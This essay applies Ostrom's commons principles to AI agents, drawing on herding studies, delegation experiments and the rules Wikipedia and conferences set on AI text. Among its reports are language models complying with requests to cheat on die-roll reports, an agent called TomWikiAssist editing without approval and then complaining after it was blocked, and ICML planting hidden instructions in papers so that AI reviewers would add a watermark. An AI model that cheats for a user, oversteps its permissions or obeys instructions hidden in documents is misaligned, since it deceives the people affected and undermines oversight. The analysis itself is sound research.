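In the 1980s, Baringo in northern Kenya was at the centre of a debate about herders who mismanaged their range. Little (1985), in *Absentee herd owners and part-time pastoralists*, suggested that some of the blame belonged instead to ranchers, livestock traders and townsmen who owned animals there. Later studies, which Fernandez-Gimenez (1999) summarises in *Reconsidering the Role of Absentee Herd Owners*, argued more generally that investors with other income had little reason to limit grazing or follow local custom, and that the people these investors hired were usually poor and took less part in managing the pasture.

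This view combines several mechanisms that can operate separately. One is information, since an owner in town may not know that the grass is thinning or which land the neighbours are saving for winter. Another is reputation, since gossip and shame are easy ways to enforce a rule but have little effect on someone who never meets the people harmed.

Absentee owners may also have a shorter time horizon. Suppose overgrazing earns an owner an extra 100 this year and costs 20 in every later year. A herder who expects to stay ten more years would gain 100 but lose 200, so he has good reason to hold back. An investor who plans to sell the herd in three years would lose only 60 and come out 40 ahead, because the buyer pays for the cattle, whatever the condition of the pasture. Fishing fleets that empty one bay and then sail to the next are the extreme case.

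The last channel is the agent's instructions. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when an agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. A hired herder on a fixed wage may keep the animals on the nearest grass to save a long walk, which harms both the owner and the neighbours. But an obedient herder, told to fatten the cattle as fast as possible, may serve the owner well and still ruin the pasture for the neighbours. Better supervision stops the herder from neglecting the owner's interests, but it does not protect the neighbours from harmful instructions. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that faithfully do what their designers intend.

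### Herders in Kenya, Mongolia and Cameroon

The Galole Orma of north-eastern Kenya are cattle herders who traditionally shared their grazing land. *The Political Economy of Changing Property Rights* (Ensminger and Rutten, 1991) reports that as many of them settled in villages, wealthy families kept a few milk cows nearby and sent most of their cattle to remote camps. Sons had once looked after the camps, but more of them now went to school, and hired herders took their place. Owners complained that the hired men did worse work and blamed them for much of the 70 per cent loss of livestock in the 1984 drought. They complained less about herders in the villages, whom they could watch every day.

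Those complaints come from employers, so they are weak evidence about the herders. The owners' response is better documented. In the early 1960s the elders of Wayu closed a small area around the village to outside herds during the wet season. By 1985 the area extended a day's walk in every direction and was closed all year. In 1987 some wealthy households wanted to enlarge it again to include their cattle camps. This would probably have forced the remaining nomads to settle.

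Enforcement had also changed. Until the early 1980s, herdboys reported trespassers to the elders, whose rules needed broad support because anyone who disliked a rule could refuse to help enforce it. By the middle of the decade the chief, who was a civil servant, was sending police to arrest and fine trespassers, so a smaller group could impose a rule that others opposed. Rising profits from livestock and incursions by Somali herders also pushed the Orma towards closing land, so hired labour was only one cause. Still, the usual argument does not cover this case, in which the owners had enough influence to change the rules and so did not need their herders to break them.

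Mongolia broke up its herding collectives in 1992, and many townspeople acquired animals but could not tend them in person. Fernandez-Gimenez surveyed 102 herding households in two districts, Jinst and Bayan-Ovoo, and found that 44 per cent were tending livestock for absentee owners. If the general view were right, those households would have stayed closer to town and moved less.

| Average per household | Jinst, with absentee stock | Jinst, without | Bayan-Ovoo, with absentee stock | Bayan-Ovoo, without |
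|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves per year | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Distance between camps (km) | 13 | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| Total distance over two years (km) | 91 | 110 | 93 | 70 |

The only one of these differences that was statistically significant was in Jinst, where households with absentee stock moved more often. About 86 per cent of the owners were relatives, friends or acquaintances of the herder. In return for the herding, they found a truck for the next move, helped to cut hay, or gave the herder's children a place to live during the school year. This help made it easier for herders to stay far from town. The herders also nearly always had animals of their own, so they would have suffered from any damage to the pasture.

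The survey cannot show that tending absentee owners' livestock causes herders to move more often, because owners may have chosen capable herders who already did. In Bayan-Ovoo, 90 per cent of the wealthiest households tended absentee stock, compared with half or fewer in the other groups. The evidence on land rights was also mixed, since households with absentee stock there had less access to winter shelters.

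Altanbulag, a district on the edge of the capital, Ulaanbaatar, fits the pessimistic view much better. Many of the owners there are city residents or institutions with no family tie to the herder, and often both owner and herder come from outside the district. Local herders have complained about conflicts over pasture and campsites. But the local government charges a fee for absentee herds, and it had not expelled the outsiders when Fernandez-Gimenez wrote.

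The anthropologist Mark Moritz and colleagues followed herds in northern Cameroon over several years. *Herding contracts and pastoral mobility* (Ohio State, 2015) reports no major differences in movement between herds under contract and independent ones. Absentee owners were also as committed as independent herders to the region's practice of open access. *The social context of herding contracts in the Far North Region* (Moritz, Ritchey and Kari, 2011) found that contracts varied a great deal, and suggested that the social relationships behind them may explain why the contracts did no harm.

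The case of Cameroon's Logone Floodplain fits poorly with Hardin's prediction that open access ends in ruin. Moritz, in *Studying the Impacts of Refugee Pastoralists on the Logone Floodplain*, writes that mobile herders had been managing the floodplain's grazing sustainably under open access. *Ideal Free Distributions of Mobile Pastoralists in Multiple Seasonal Grazing Areas* (2014) offers an explanation. Herders who are free to move go wherever there is more forage per animal, which spreads the herds out without anyone assigning places. The region had no rule against outsiders for absentee owners to weaken, and these owners gained as much as anyone from letting their herds move.

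Distance alone cannot explain these findings, because owners lived away from their herds in all three countries. Absentee ownership seems to do little harm when the herder has a stake in the same pasture, when owner and herder know each other well, and when the owner doesn't mind the animals going far away. It does more harm when owners want their cattle close by and the local authorities side with them, as at Wayu, or profit from their presence, as at Altanbulag. Three countries are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The Mongolian and Cameroonian comparisons also concern movement, which is only an indirect guide to the condition of the grass.

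### From hired herders to AI agents

An AI agent can have broad general knowledge but little local knowledge. For example, the crawlers that burden the Linux archives load pages one at a time, although anyone familiar with the site would copy the whole history at once. A hired herder from the district would know which pasture the neighbours are saving for spring. An AI agent is more likely to have this information if somebody has written it down where the agent will find it.

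Identification is a bigger problem. Neighbours can recognise a herder and usually find out who owns the animals. A website's operator often cannot tell which company sent a bot, let alone which person wanted the answer, and the curl project could not enforce its bans on bug reporters. Without a reliable link between an agent and its principal, a community cannot build a record of who behaves well.

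Instructions matter for AI agents as they do for herders. A person who asks for every possible flaw in a program is unlikely to add that the maintainers have only a few hours to read the answer, and may not know it. A company that builds agents could know, since it can see the same complaint coming from many places, but its customers pay it for results and the maintainers pay it nothing.

Responsibility for damage is also harder to assign when an AI agent causes it. A village can hold the herder or the owner responsible, but with an AI agent the candidates include the user, the firm that offers the agent and the developer of the underlying model, and each can blame the others. Altanbulag is a closer comparison than Jinst because the people affected may have no ties to any of these parties. Wayu is a reason to watch principals' political activity as well as their agents' activity online.

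The comparison with herders breaks down in three respects:

- **Copying.** A herder who misjudges a pasture damages that pasture. If a million people use the same model, its misjudgement can affect a million tasks in a day. A correction can spread just as quickly, which no village could achieve by training its herders.
- **Livelihood.** An AI agent owns no goats and has no children at the local school. A fine or a bad name affects it only through the people who use or sell it, so the stake that seems to have restrained Mongolian herders has to come from somewhere else.
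- **Design.** Nobody can build a herder who will always respect the winter pasture. A developer can at least try to build an agent that follows shared rules, even when its user would gain from breaking them.

Design is the most promising of these differences, but it helps only if someone wants such an agent. Several experiments have tested what people choose when they delegate a social dilemma to a machine.

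### Handing over a shared risk

In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account. Everyone kept their remaining money if the account reached 120, but otherwise had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. A player who gave a fair share of 20 in a successful group kept 20, while one who gave nothing in a failed group could expect to keep 4 on average.

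Some participants played for themselves. Others had to choose one of five simple programs to play for them or set a program's rules, and could not change the program once the game began. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 20 of 23 when programs played. People picked generous programs more often than the researchers had predicted from earlier games. Domingos and colleagues suggest that choosing in advance makes people think about the final result and keeps them from reacting angrily when somebody else gives too little.

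The number of groups is small, and if delegation had no effect, chance would produce an advantage at least this large about one time in six. The advantage also did not persist in mixed groups of three people and three programs. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed slightly more.

Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review of such research, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest that unequal payoffs may be the reason. For example, a group succeeds if all six programs give 2 every round, and each person keeps 20. It also succeeds if three programs give 4 every round and three give nothing, but then the people whose programs gave keep nothing and the other three keep 40 each. Someone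 playing in person could notice this after a few rounds and give less.

A larger study gives less reason for optimism. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50 per cent risk of loss. At that risk, a player who contributes a fair share ends up with 20 units on average, the same as one who contributes nothing in a group that fails, so groups have less reason to cooperate. People who programmed a delegate contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves, but their groups were no more likely to succeed. When players could choose among five amounts instead of three, the delegating groups did significantly worse, while 91 per cent of groups whose members played for themselves reached the target. Payoffs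 were also more unequal within the delegating groups.

Delegating groups had trouble hitting the target precisely. With three amounts to choose from, they overshot in the first game, collecting about 92 units on average. They then revised their programs for an unexpected second game and averaged just under 80, but the totals varied widely, and a group that collects 78 fails just as one that collects nothing does. People who play in person can make up a small shortfall in the last round. Committing to a program in advance therefore protects cooperation against anger but also prevents useful adjustments.

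These delegates followed a few fixed rules, whereas a modern AI agent could adjust its contributions as the game went on. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether language models do this when they play only with each other.

### Orders that nobody has to spell out

In the collective-risk games, participants could openly choose a selfish program, but many real instructions are vaguer. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die privately ten times and report the results, and paid them one cent per point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it. Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, produced very similar results.

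| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine given rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine given examples | Choose training data that was honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

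Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to spell out a lie as they would when writing a rule to report every die roll of one as a six. Many absentee owners are in the same position when they ask only for fat cattle.

People usually instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, which falls somewhere between a rule and a dial. When participants wrote such instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. When instructed to cheat fully, about half the human agents refused, although they earned more for following the instruction, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced compliance with requests to cheat but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective was a strongly worded ban on the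 particular form of cheating, placed in the user's own message, but a dishonest user has no reason to add one.

The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current models. The participants' preference for a vague instruction is more likely to last, because it depends on people. The refusals also matter for a commons, because a hired herder who will not take the owner's cattle onto a neighbour's winter pasture protects that pasture. Replacing the herder with an agent that always obeys removes the protection.

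Delegation does not always make people less considerate. In the economic games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants often let a language model decide for them when the other person could not tell. Payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. People were also about as generous to those who had chosen to delegate as to those whose decisions had been randomly assigned to the model.

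### When cooperative agents change nothing

A government that required all AI agents to cooperate might not change what people do. Hintze and Adami (2024) show why with a mathematical model in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. Han and colleagues warn that people tend to exploit machines they expect to be cooperative.

In the model, each member of a group can contribute 1 unit of money to a common pool, which grows by a factor of r and is divided equally among the group. With five members and r equal to 3, a contribution adds 3 to the pool but returns only 0.6 to the contributor. Everyone would gain if all contributed, yet each person does better by keeping the money. If two of the other members are AI agents that must always contribute, they add 1.2 to everyone's payoff, including that of a person who gives nothing, and contributing still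 costs that person a net 0.4.

Letting people control the agents around them does not help either. In the simulations, players set those agents to cooperate but kept withholding their own money. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who can program other people's cars to give way.

Cooperation became easier only when agents copied the person they were playing with. If two agents copy a player's contribution, it brings two more with it. The three contributions return 1.8 to the player, who has paid 1. In general, contributing pays when

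r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

where k is the number of other members and ρ is the share of them that are AI agents. With four others, r must be at least 5 if none is an agent, about 1.67 if half are, and 1 if all are.

The model treats agents as players without principals. In the example, a principal whose agent copies the contribution also puts in 1 and receives 1.8, a gain of 0.8. But if that principal switched to an agent that never contributes, while the other agent went on copying, the principal would gain 1.2 by contributing nothing. People then face the same dilemma when they choose their agents. Requiring every agent to copy contributions would remove the temptation to switch, provided somebody could check which agents complied.

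## Boundaries, locally fitted rules and a say in making them

A group that wants its members' AI agents to cooperate has to know who its members are and have the authority to make rules for them. Four of Ostrom's design principles cover these requirements: clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions and match burdens to benefits, participation in rule-making, and outside recognition of the right to organise.

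Boundaries make restraint worthwhile. Suppose ten herders each take one cow off a crowded pasture. If nobody else may graze there, the grass recovers and all ten benefit. Without that limit, newcomers can bring ten more cows, and the herders have given up income for nothing. Robinson (2019), in *Open property and complex mosaics*, adds that secure boundaries assure users that they will benefit in the long term, which gives them a reason to look after the resource.

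Törbel's limit on cows suited the place because it depended on each family's winter feed. A distant government might have allowed five cows per household, whatever the state of the grass. Rules also need to divide the work fairly. If the farmers who take the most water do the least digging, the others will eventually stop digging. Cox and colleagues found in their review that a fair match between benefits and contributions was among the features that best distinguished successful communities from failed ones.

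Letting users help make the rules brings in what they know. Canada's inshore fishers, for example, noticed that cod were shrinking, an observation government scientists left out. Participation also limits what a minority can impose on others. Herders at Wayu in Kenya lost that protection when police took over enforcement.

Recognition stops a government from undoing such arrangements, as Ceylon's did in 1933 when it let outsiders own shares in a village's beach nets. But recognition cannot create the arrangements, which may be why many communities that failed also had it.

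### A boundary for agents

Distance used to help keep outsiders off a pasture, because herders had to walk there. An AI agent can reach any public website in moments, and one person can run a thousand agents. If each agent has its own account and the website sets a quota per account, that person gets a thousand quotas. Any limit therefore has to apply to the person or organization the agents act for, which the website usually can't identify.

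| Measure | How it works | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A company's bot signs each request with a cryptographic key, and the site checks the signature | Which customer gave the order | Small developers may struggle to get onto approved lists |
| Proof that a person is present | The visitor solves a puzzle, shows a passport or scans an eye | Whether that person wrote what they submit | Less privacy, and no entry for people without documents |
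| Invitation or vouching | A member answers for a newcomer | Whether the member looked carefully | It shuts out people without contacts |
| Fee or deposit | Each submission or request costs money | Whether the sender is honest | It weighs most on poor users |
| Rate limit | The site caps requests per account | How many accounts one person has | It slows heavy but useful users |

The measures work better in combination. A limit of ten submissions a day per account does little if someone can open 1,000 free accounts and send 10,000. If each account requires a deposit of 5, opening 1,000 of them ties up 5,000.

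A deposit on each submission can also match burdens to benefits. If the deposit is 5 and reviewers keep it only when a submission is junk, an author with a 2 per cent junk rate loses 0.10 per submission on average, while one with a 90 per cent rate loses 4.50. But reviewers then profit from rejecting submissions, and some honest contributors cannot spare 5 even for a week.

Strict boundaries also keep out newcomers, whom volunteer projects need. Newcomers are the people most likely to break a rule about AI by accident. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) found in interviews that new editors had difficulty using AI tools well because they had not yet learned to judge the output by the encyclopaedia's standards.

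Mobile herders show that a commons can last without clear boundaries. In many dry regions rainfall varies by more than 30 per cent from year to year, and the grass is so thin and scattered that guarding it isn't worth the effort. Robinson describes systems like the one on Cameroon's Logone Floodplain, where herders may enter any pasture and spread out without being directed. They learn from scouts, and now by mobile phone, which pastures are already crowded. Attempts to give mobile herders fixed territories have broken up rangelands and caused conflict. But open access may not always protect the grass. Robinson cites a rival account by Behnke, in which overgrazing may happen often but herders care more about keeping their group large enough to defend its territory.

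Robinson's own proposal is a "complex mosaic" of rights. These are strong over scarce places where many herds converge and weak elsewhere, and the rights to use a place, manage it and exclude others from it may belong to different groups.

This suits online resources better than either closing them off or leaving them fully open. Herders spread out because a crowded pasture is bad for the herder who joins it. Someone who sends an AI-written report to a volunteer isn't affected by the volunteer's backlog in the same way, so free movement will not prevent volunteers from being overloaded. A website could leave its text open to every reader, limit the requests that each principal makes to its servers, and set the strictest requirements for people who want others to review their work.

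### Two Wikipedias, two rules

English Wikipedia's volunteers had to deal with a large volume of AI text that could look more reliable than it was. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that two detectors, set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of older articles, flagged over 5 per cent of new ones. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), editors used to decide how far to trust a contributor by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. AI can now produce writing that seems to have both qualities, though it often cites sources that do not support its claims. A Taiwanese news report, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), describes an article on a beetle that cited a real French source about a different creature.

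Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI in stages. In August 2025 they changed the speedy deletion rules to deal with AI articles (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*). In November they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the following spring, a growing share of reports to administrators concerned AI (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). On 20 March 2026 the editors banned AI-generated text from both new and existing articles. More than 40 of them had joined the discussion, and support was overwhelming (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

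Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still lets editors ask AI to suggest improvements to their own writing. They may also use AI to translate articles if they know the foreign language well enough to check the result.

An AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles that same month. Editors blocked it for working without permission, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia has long required people who run automated accounts to apply for approval first. Once editors recognise a bot, they can easily enforce that rule because they don't have to show that anything it wrote was wrong.

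Text that people paste in under their own names takes much more work. Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup look for telltale phrases, check the sources and go through the author's other edits. Their guide advises them to talk to the author first, and they can take difficult cases to a public noticeboard. A detector's score alone never justifies speedy deletion. Wiki Education found that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of its student work from before ChatGPT. But some flags on current students' work came from AI text already in the articles they were editing.

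Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows editors to undo a person's edits without reviewing each one if they establish that the person has a history of AI use. Checking 200 passages at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, probably far longer than the contributor spent producing them. Removing them all is quick but loses whatever was accurate. In effect, anyone who wants a passage restored has to check it themselves.

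It is hard to know whether the ban has reduced AI text, because a fall in detected cases could mean that contributors have stopped using AI or have learned to hide it.

Korean Wikipedia's volunteers did nearly the opposite. They had too few contributors and a great deal to translate, so one of them built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles into Korean. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 editors, most of them experienced, used it in its first ten months, but it accounted for 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27.0 per cent of added content. The resulting articles were longer and drew more readers, but the tool also imported English editors' judgements about what deserved coverage.

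The tool's users were soon producing text faster than the community could review it. Editors organised extra reviewing and eventually limited how much anyone could use the tool. Every WikiVault edit carries a public tag, so editors could see the problem without a detector. Song and colleagues credit this visibility, the limits, and the tool's legitimacy as a community project. They studied only one community and interviewed only people who had used the tool, so reviewers who had never used it had less chance to complain. One of the researchers also belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which supported WikiVault.

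The two editions are still good evidence for local rules. English Wikipedia has millions of articles to protect, while the Korean edition has large gaps to fill, and a single rule for both would have served one of them badly. Their rules could differ because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers, leaves such decisions to each edition's editors.

### Papers and peer reviews

In science, moderators and conference organisers usually make the rules. In October 2025 the computer science moderators of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, said they were receiving hundreds of survey articles a month because AI had made them easy to write, and that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. They stopped accepting surveys and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting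 newcomers submit on the strength of a university email address alone. They now needed both a university address and an earlier paper on arXiv, or an endorsement from an established author.

Neither rule depends on detecting AI, and a moderator can check proof of acceptance in minutes. But the rules disadvantage honest researchers outside established networks and anyone whose argument is too new or odd for a journal.

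Conferences have a harder task because they want to know who wrote a review. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. ICLR, another large AI conference, let its 2026 reviewers use them only to polish their own writing. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone could enforce such a rule. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, had language models polish some and write others from scratch, and ran five detectors on the results.

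Pangram detected 98.3 per cent of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, although those old reviews may have been in its training data. It also labelled 3.1 per cent of the polished reviews as AI-written. If a conference allowed polished reviews and received 10,000 of them, along with 5,000 AI-written ones, Pangram would flag about 310 of the polished reviews and 4,915 of the AI-written ones, so about 6 per cent of accusations would be false. If the conference banned all AI use, flagging a polished review would no longer be a false accusation, but many polished reviews might go undetected.

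Detectors have more evidence to use in longer texts. NeurIPS, a third AI conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4 per cent of the total) to its 2026 position paper track without review because Pangram had flagged too much of their text. If a merely polished paper has ten passages, each with a 3 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance that more than half are falsely flagged is about one in seven million. This assumes that errors are independent, but Saha and colleagues warn that an author's style might trigger the same error throughout a paper. The NeurIPS organisers also looked at what authors had declared about their use of AI.

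In 2026 ICML hid instructions in white text in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any AI system that read the file to add a covert watermark to the review. In March the organisers announced that they had rejected 497 papers, each with an author who had agreed not to use AI when reviewing but had submitted watermarked reviews. The check missed reviewers who noticed the hidden text or gave an AI system their own summary of the paper, so there were probably more offenders than it caught.

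These rules are easiest to enforce when they concern something a volunteer can see, such as a tag, a permission or proof of acceptance. Curl's maintainers reached a similar position when they stopped asking reporters whether they had used AI. Fitting rules to local conditions therefore includes basing them on what the people on duty can check.

### Translations of the principles

Some researchers have tried to turn Ostrom's list into guidance for data and AI. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) is written for people who want to manage a shared collection of data. It restates each principle and adds questions for founders to answer. The questions cover the data, money, contributors' time and behaviour in forums. Under this framework, a project draws its boundary by deciding its purpose, its values and who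 it is for.

The translation weakens at least one principle. Under Ostrom's seventh, governments should leave users free to make their own institutions. Ruhaak and colleagues instead ask how far a project's decisions comply with rules such as data protection law. A project could comply fully and still have no defence against a ministry that overruled it. The Mozilla Foundation, which also publishes the framework, calls it a work in progress and invites comments, but offers no evidence that projects following it last longer.

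*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies Ostrom's eight principles to five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy) and rates how developed existing institutions are in each of the 40 combinations. It finds the biggest gaps in graduated sanctions and in the governance of energy. Public computing programmes in the United States and Europe do well on monitoring but poorly on collective choice, because officials decide who gets machine time. To give users a say, the paper suggests an elected allocation board or a council of user institutions.

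It also describes the right to organise in practical terms, as the legal forms through which a community can hold rights, such as a trust, a cooperative or a foundation. Legal form may not be enough for some of the groups that AI affects. Publishers who jointly set terms for crawlers, or firms that agree to keep hiring trainees, could face scrutiny under competition law because these are agreements between rivals.

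The ratings are the author's judgement, "a map, not a measurement". The taxonomy also includes the claim that institutions last longer if they pool several kinds of resource. Testing this would require comparing failed institutions with surviving ones, and most of the taxonomy's examples are too young to have proved durable. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) is more mathematical and models the principles as features that change the payoffs to people and AI agents inside firms. Such a model can show that a rule would work under certain assumptions, but not that real users would follow it. The experience of Wikipedia's editors and the conference organisers is better evidence, although nobody designed it as a test.

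### Who should have a vote?

Ostrom's third principle is hard to apply when a rule affects the whole public. English Wikipedia's AI rule affects everyone who reads the encyclopaedia or uses an AI system trained on it. Anyone who edits could have joined the discussion, but readers who would accept more errors in return for wider coverage had no obvious way to say so.

Giving every appropriator a vote would mean giving one to the companies whose crawlers copy the whole site. Votes in proportion to use would be worse, since bots account for most of the traffic that is most expensive to serve. The people with the best claim to a say may not be users. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data, a community has authority over data about itself, including the authority to keep others out.

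Splitting up the rights, as herders do in Robinson's mosaics, looks more workable than having one electorate decide everything. Editors and maintainers could set the daily rules, because they do the work and know what they can enforce. Readers could have a say in larger, less frequent decisions, such as whether to sell AI companies privileged access or to close an archive. They could elect some members of a governing board, or the project could consult a random panel of readers.

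Giving the people affected a say in the rules is harder for expertise and trust. Professional associations already set training rules in fields such as medicine and law, but only people who have already qualified can vote. Patients, clients and the graduates whom firms never hired have no vote, although they have more to lose if training stops. No such association sets rules to protect trust in strangers. The rules that affect it most come from legislatures and from the companies that run phone networks, marketplaces and social media, and those companies answer first to their shareholders.

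## Communication, reciprocity and sanctions

People can vote for a rule and then break it. A herder who has agreed to take a cow off the pasture still gains by leaving it there. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and in standard economic models of shared resources, too, a promise that nobody can enforce changes nothing. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this by letting people in a laboratory talk, fine one another, or do both.

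### A game for eight players

Each of eight players receives 10 tokens a round in one version of the game and 25 in another. A token earns 5 cents if the player keeps it out of the shared resource, much as a fisher might spend a day working in a factory. The tokens that players put into the resource produce a joint yield, in cents, of

23X − 0.25X²

where X is the total from all eight. Players divide the yield in proportion to the tokens they put in. The first token therefore earns almost 23 cents, but every extra one lowers the return on all of them by a quarter of a cent.

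A group that invests X tokens in the commons earns 18X − 0.25X² cents more than it would by investing them elsewhere at 5 cents each. This surplus is largest when 18 − 0.5X = 0, so the group does best by investing 36 tokens, for a surplus of 324 cents.

A player acting alone counts only the damage to their own return. A player with x of the X tokens in the resource earns a surplus of x × (18 − 0.25X), and one more token adds about 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x. If all eight players act alike, X equals 8x, and the gain from another token reaches zero when x is 8. The group then has 64 tokens in the resource and a surplus of 128 cents, 40 per cent of its maximum. The group's surplus is highest at 36 tokens, but at that total a player with four tokens in the resource gains 7.75 cents by adding a fifth, while the other seven together lose 8 cents.

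The earnings reported in Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) match this solution. With 10 tokens each, players would earn 91 cents a round at the optimum and 66 cents at the self-interested equilibrium. The article prints the coefficient as 25, but only 0.25 produces these figures.

When players could not communicate, they overused the resource, as the theory predicts, though hardly any settled on eight tokens. They put in more tokens until returns fell sharply, cut back, and then put in more again.

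### Talk, fines and revenge

The table gives results for players with 25 tokens, from Ostrom's later summary in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002). Players who could impose a fine had to pay a fee to do so, and the last column deducts both fines and fees.

| Condition | Share of the attainable surplus | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
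| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed system of fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then imposed system of fines | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then a system of fines the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Ostrom's 1999 article gives somewhat different figures, with the first group just below zero and the third at 62 per cent. In both versions, fines without communication achieved little or nothing after costs, and groups that chose their own fines did best.

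The last row, however, overstates the benefit of letting groups choose, because it covers only the four groups out of six that adopted fines. The other two averaged 56 per cent. All six averaged about 81 per cent before costs, slightly less than groups that talked once and had fines imposed on them. The four may also have been the groups whose members already trusted one another. A later experiment, *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, found no significant difference between rules that participants chose and rules that the experimenters imposed. The laboratory evidence that talking helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that voting on penalties does.

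Talking helped players find the best plan, and it also let them make promises and complain when others broke them. When another researcher, Moir, only told players which total would earn the group most, they changed their behaviour for just one round. Players who talked could see when the total was too high but not who was responsible, so they scolded the whole group. Remarks such as "Some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to make cheats return to the agreement.

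Communication worked less well when players could take more. Players who had 10 tokens each and a discussion before every round earned 99 per cent of the surplus and broke their agreements in 19 of 368 decisions, or 5 per cent. Players with 25 tokens broke them 13 per cent of the time. Ostrom compares the 10-token players to farmers who cut trees with handsaws and the 25-token players to farmers with chain saws. If everyone else keeps to an equal share of the best plan, a player with 10 tokens who cheats can cost the others 43 cents a round. A cheat with 25 tokens who maximises profit will put in about 20 and cost the others about 122 cents, before the halving of all payments in the 25-token game. AI delegation resembles the chain saw because it lets someone who could once write one security report a week send fifty.

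Fines worked badly when players could not talk, because players overused them. A player paid 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Most fines fell on heavy users, but some players who had been fined seem to have retaliated by fining light users, whom they suspected of fining them. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge".

In 2010 Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues tested communication and punishment in a more lifelike setting. Participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, which grew back faster where other tokens remained. They again paid to punish one another, but punishment did not raise the total harvest unless they could also talk. Arizona State University reported the result in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

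Results from public goods experiments have been more favourable to punishment. In a study Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, people in groups of four could contribute money to a common project. In groups that stayed together, members contributed about 85 per cent of their money on average when they could pay to punish one another, and under 40 per cent when they could not. Higher contributions do not necessarily mean higher earnings, though, because both the punisher and the person punished lose money.

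How people use punishment, and how well it works, also varies from place to place. In 2008 Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published results from a similar game with students in 16 places. In some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, and the chance to punish raised cooperation much less.

That comparison suggests that results from one campus may not apply elsewhere, and it still covered only students. Ostrom's players earned 15 to 25 dollars in about an hour, had identical resources and knew exactly how the game worked. Farmers who share a canal differ in wealth, know less about the water, and will still be neighbours next year. Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a game with villagers in rural Colombia who do depend on a commons, and those who could talk did better than those under a weakly enforced outside rule.

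### Small fines and cheap courts

Irrigators and herders have found ways to punish cheats without the revenge that spoiled the laboratory games. Ostrom's fourth, fifth and sixth design principles describe these methods: monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small, and a quick way to settle disputes.

Monitoring takes effort and benefits everyone, so each user would rather leave it to somebody else. Weissing and Ostrom modelled water theft as a game and found that theft stays limited only if monitors gain enough from catching thieves to make the effort worthwhile. Törbel's official kept half of each fine. But a guard who lives on fines alone earns nothing once everybody obeys, and may stop looking. This problem did not arise in Valencia, because the next farmer in line for water had his own reason to watch the gate.

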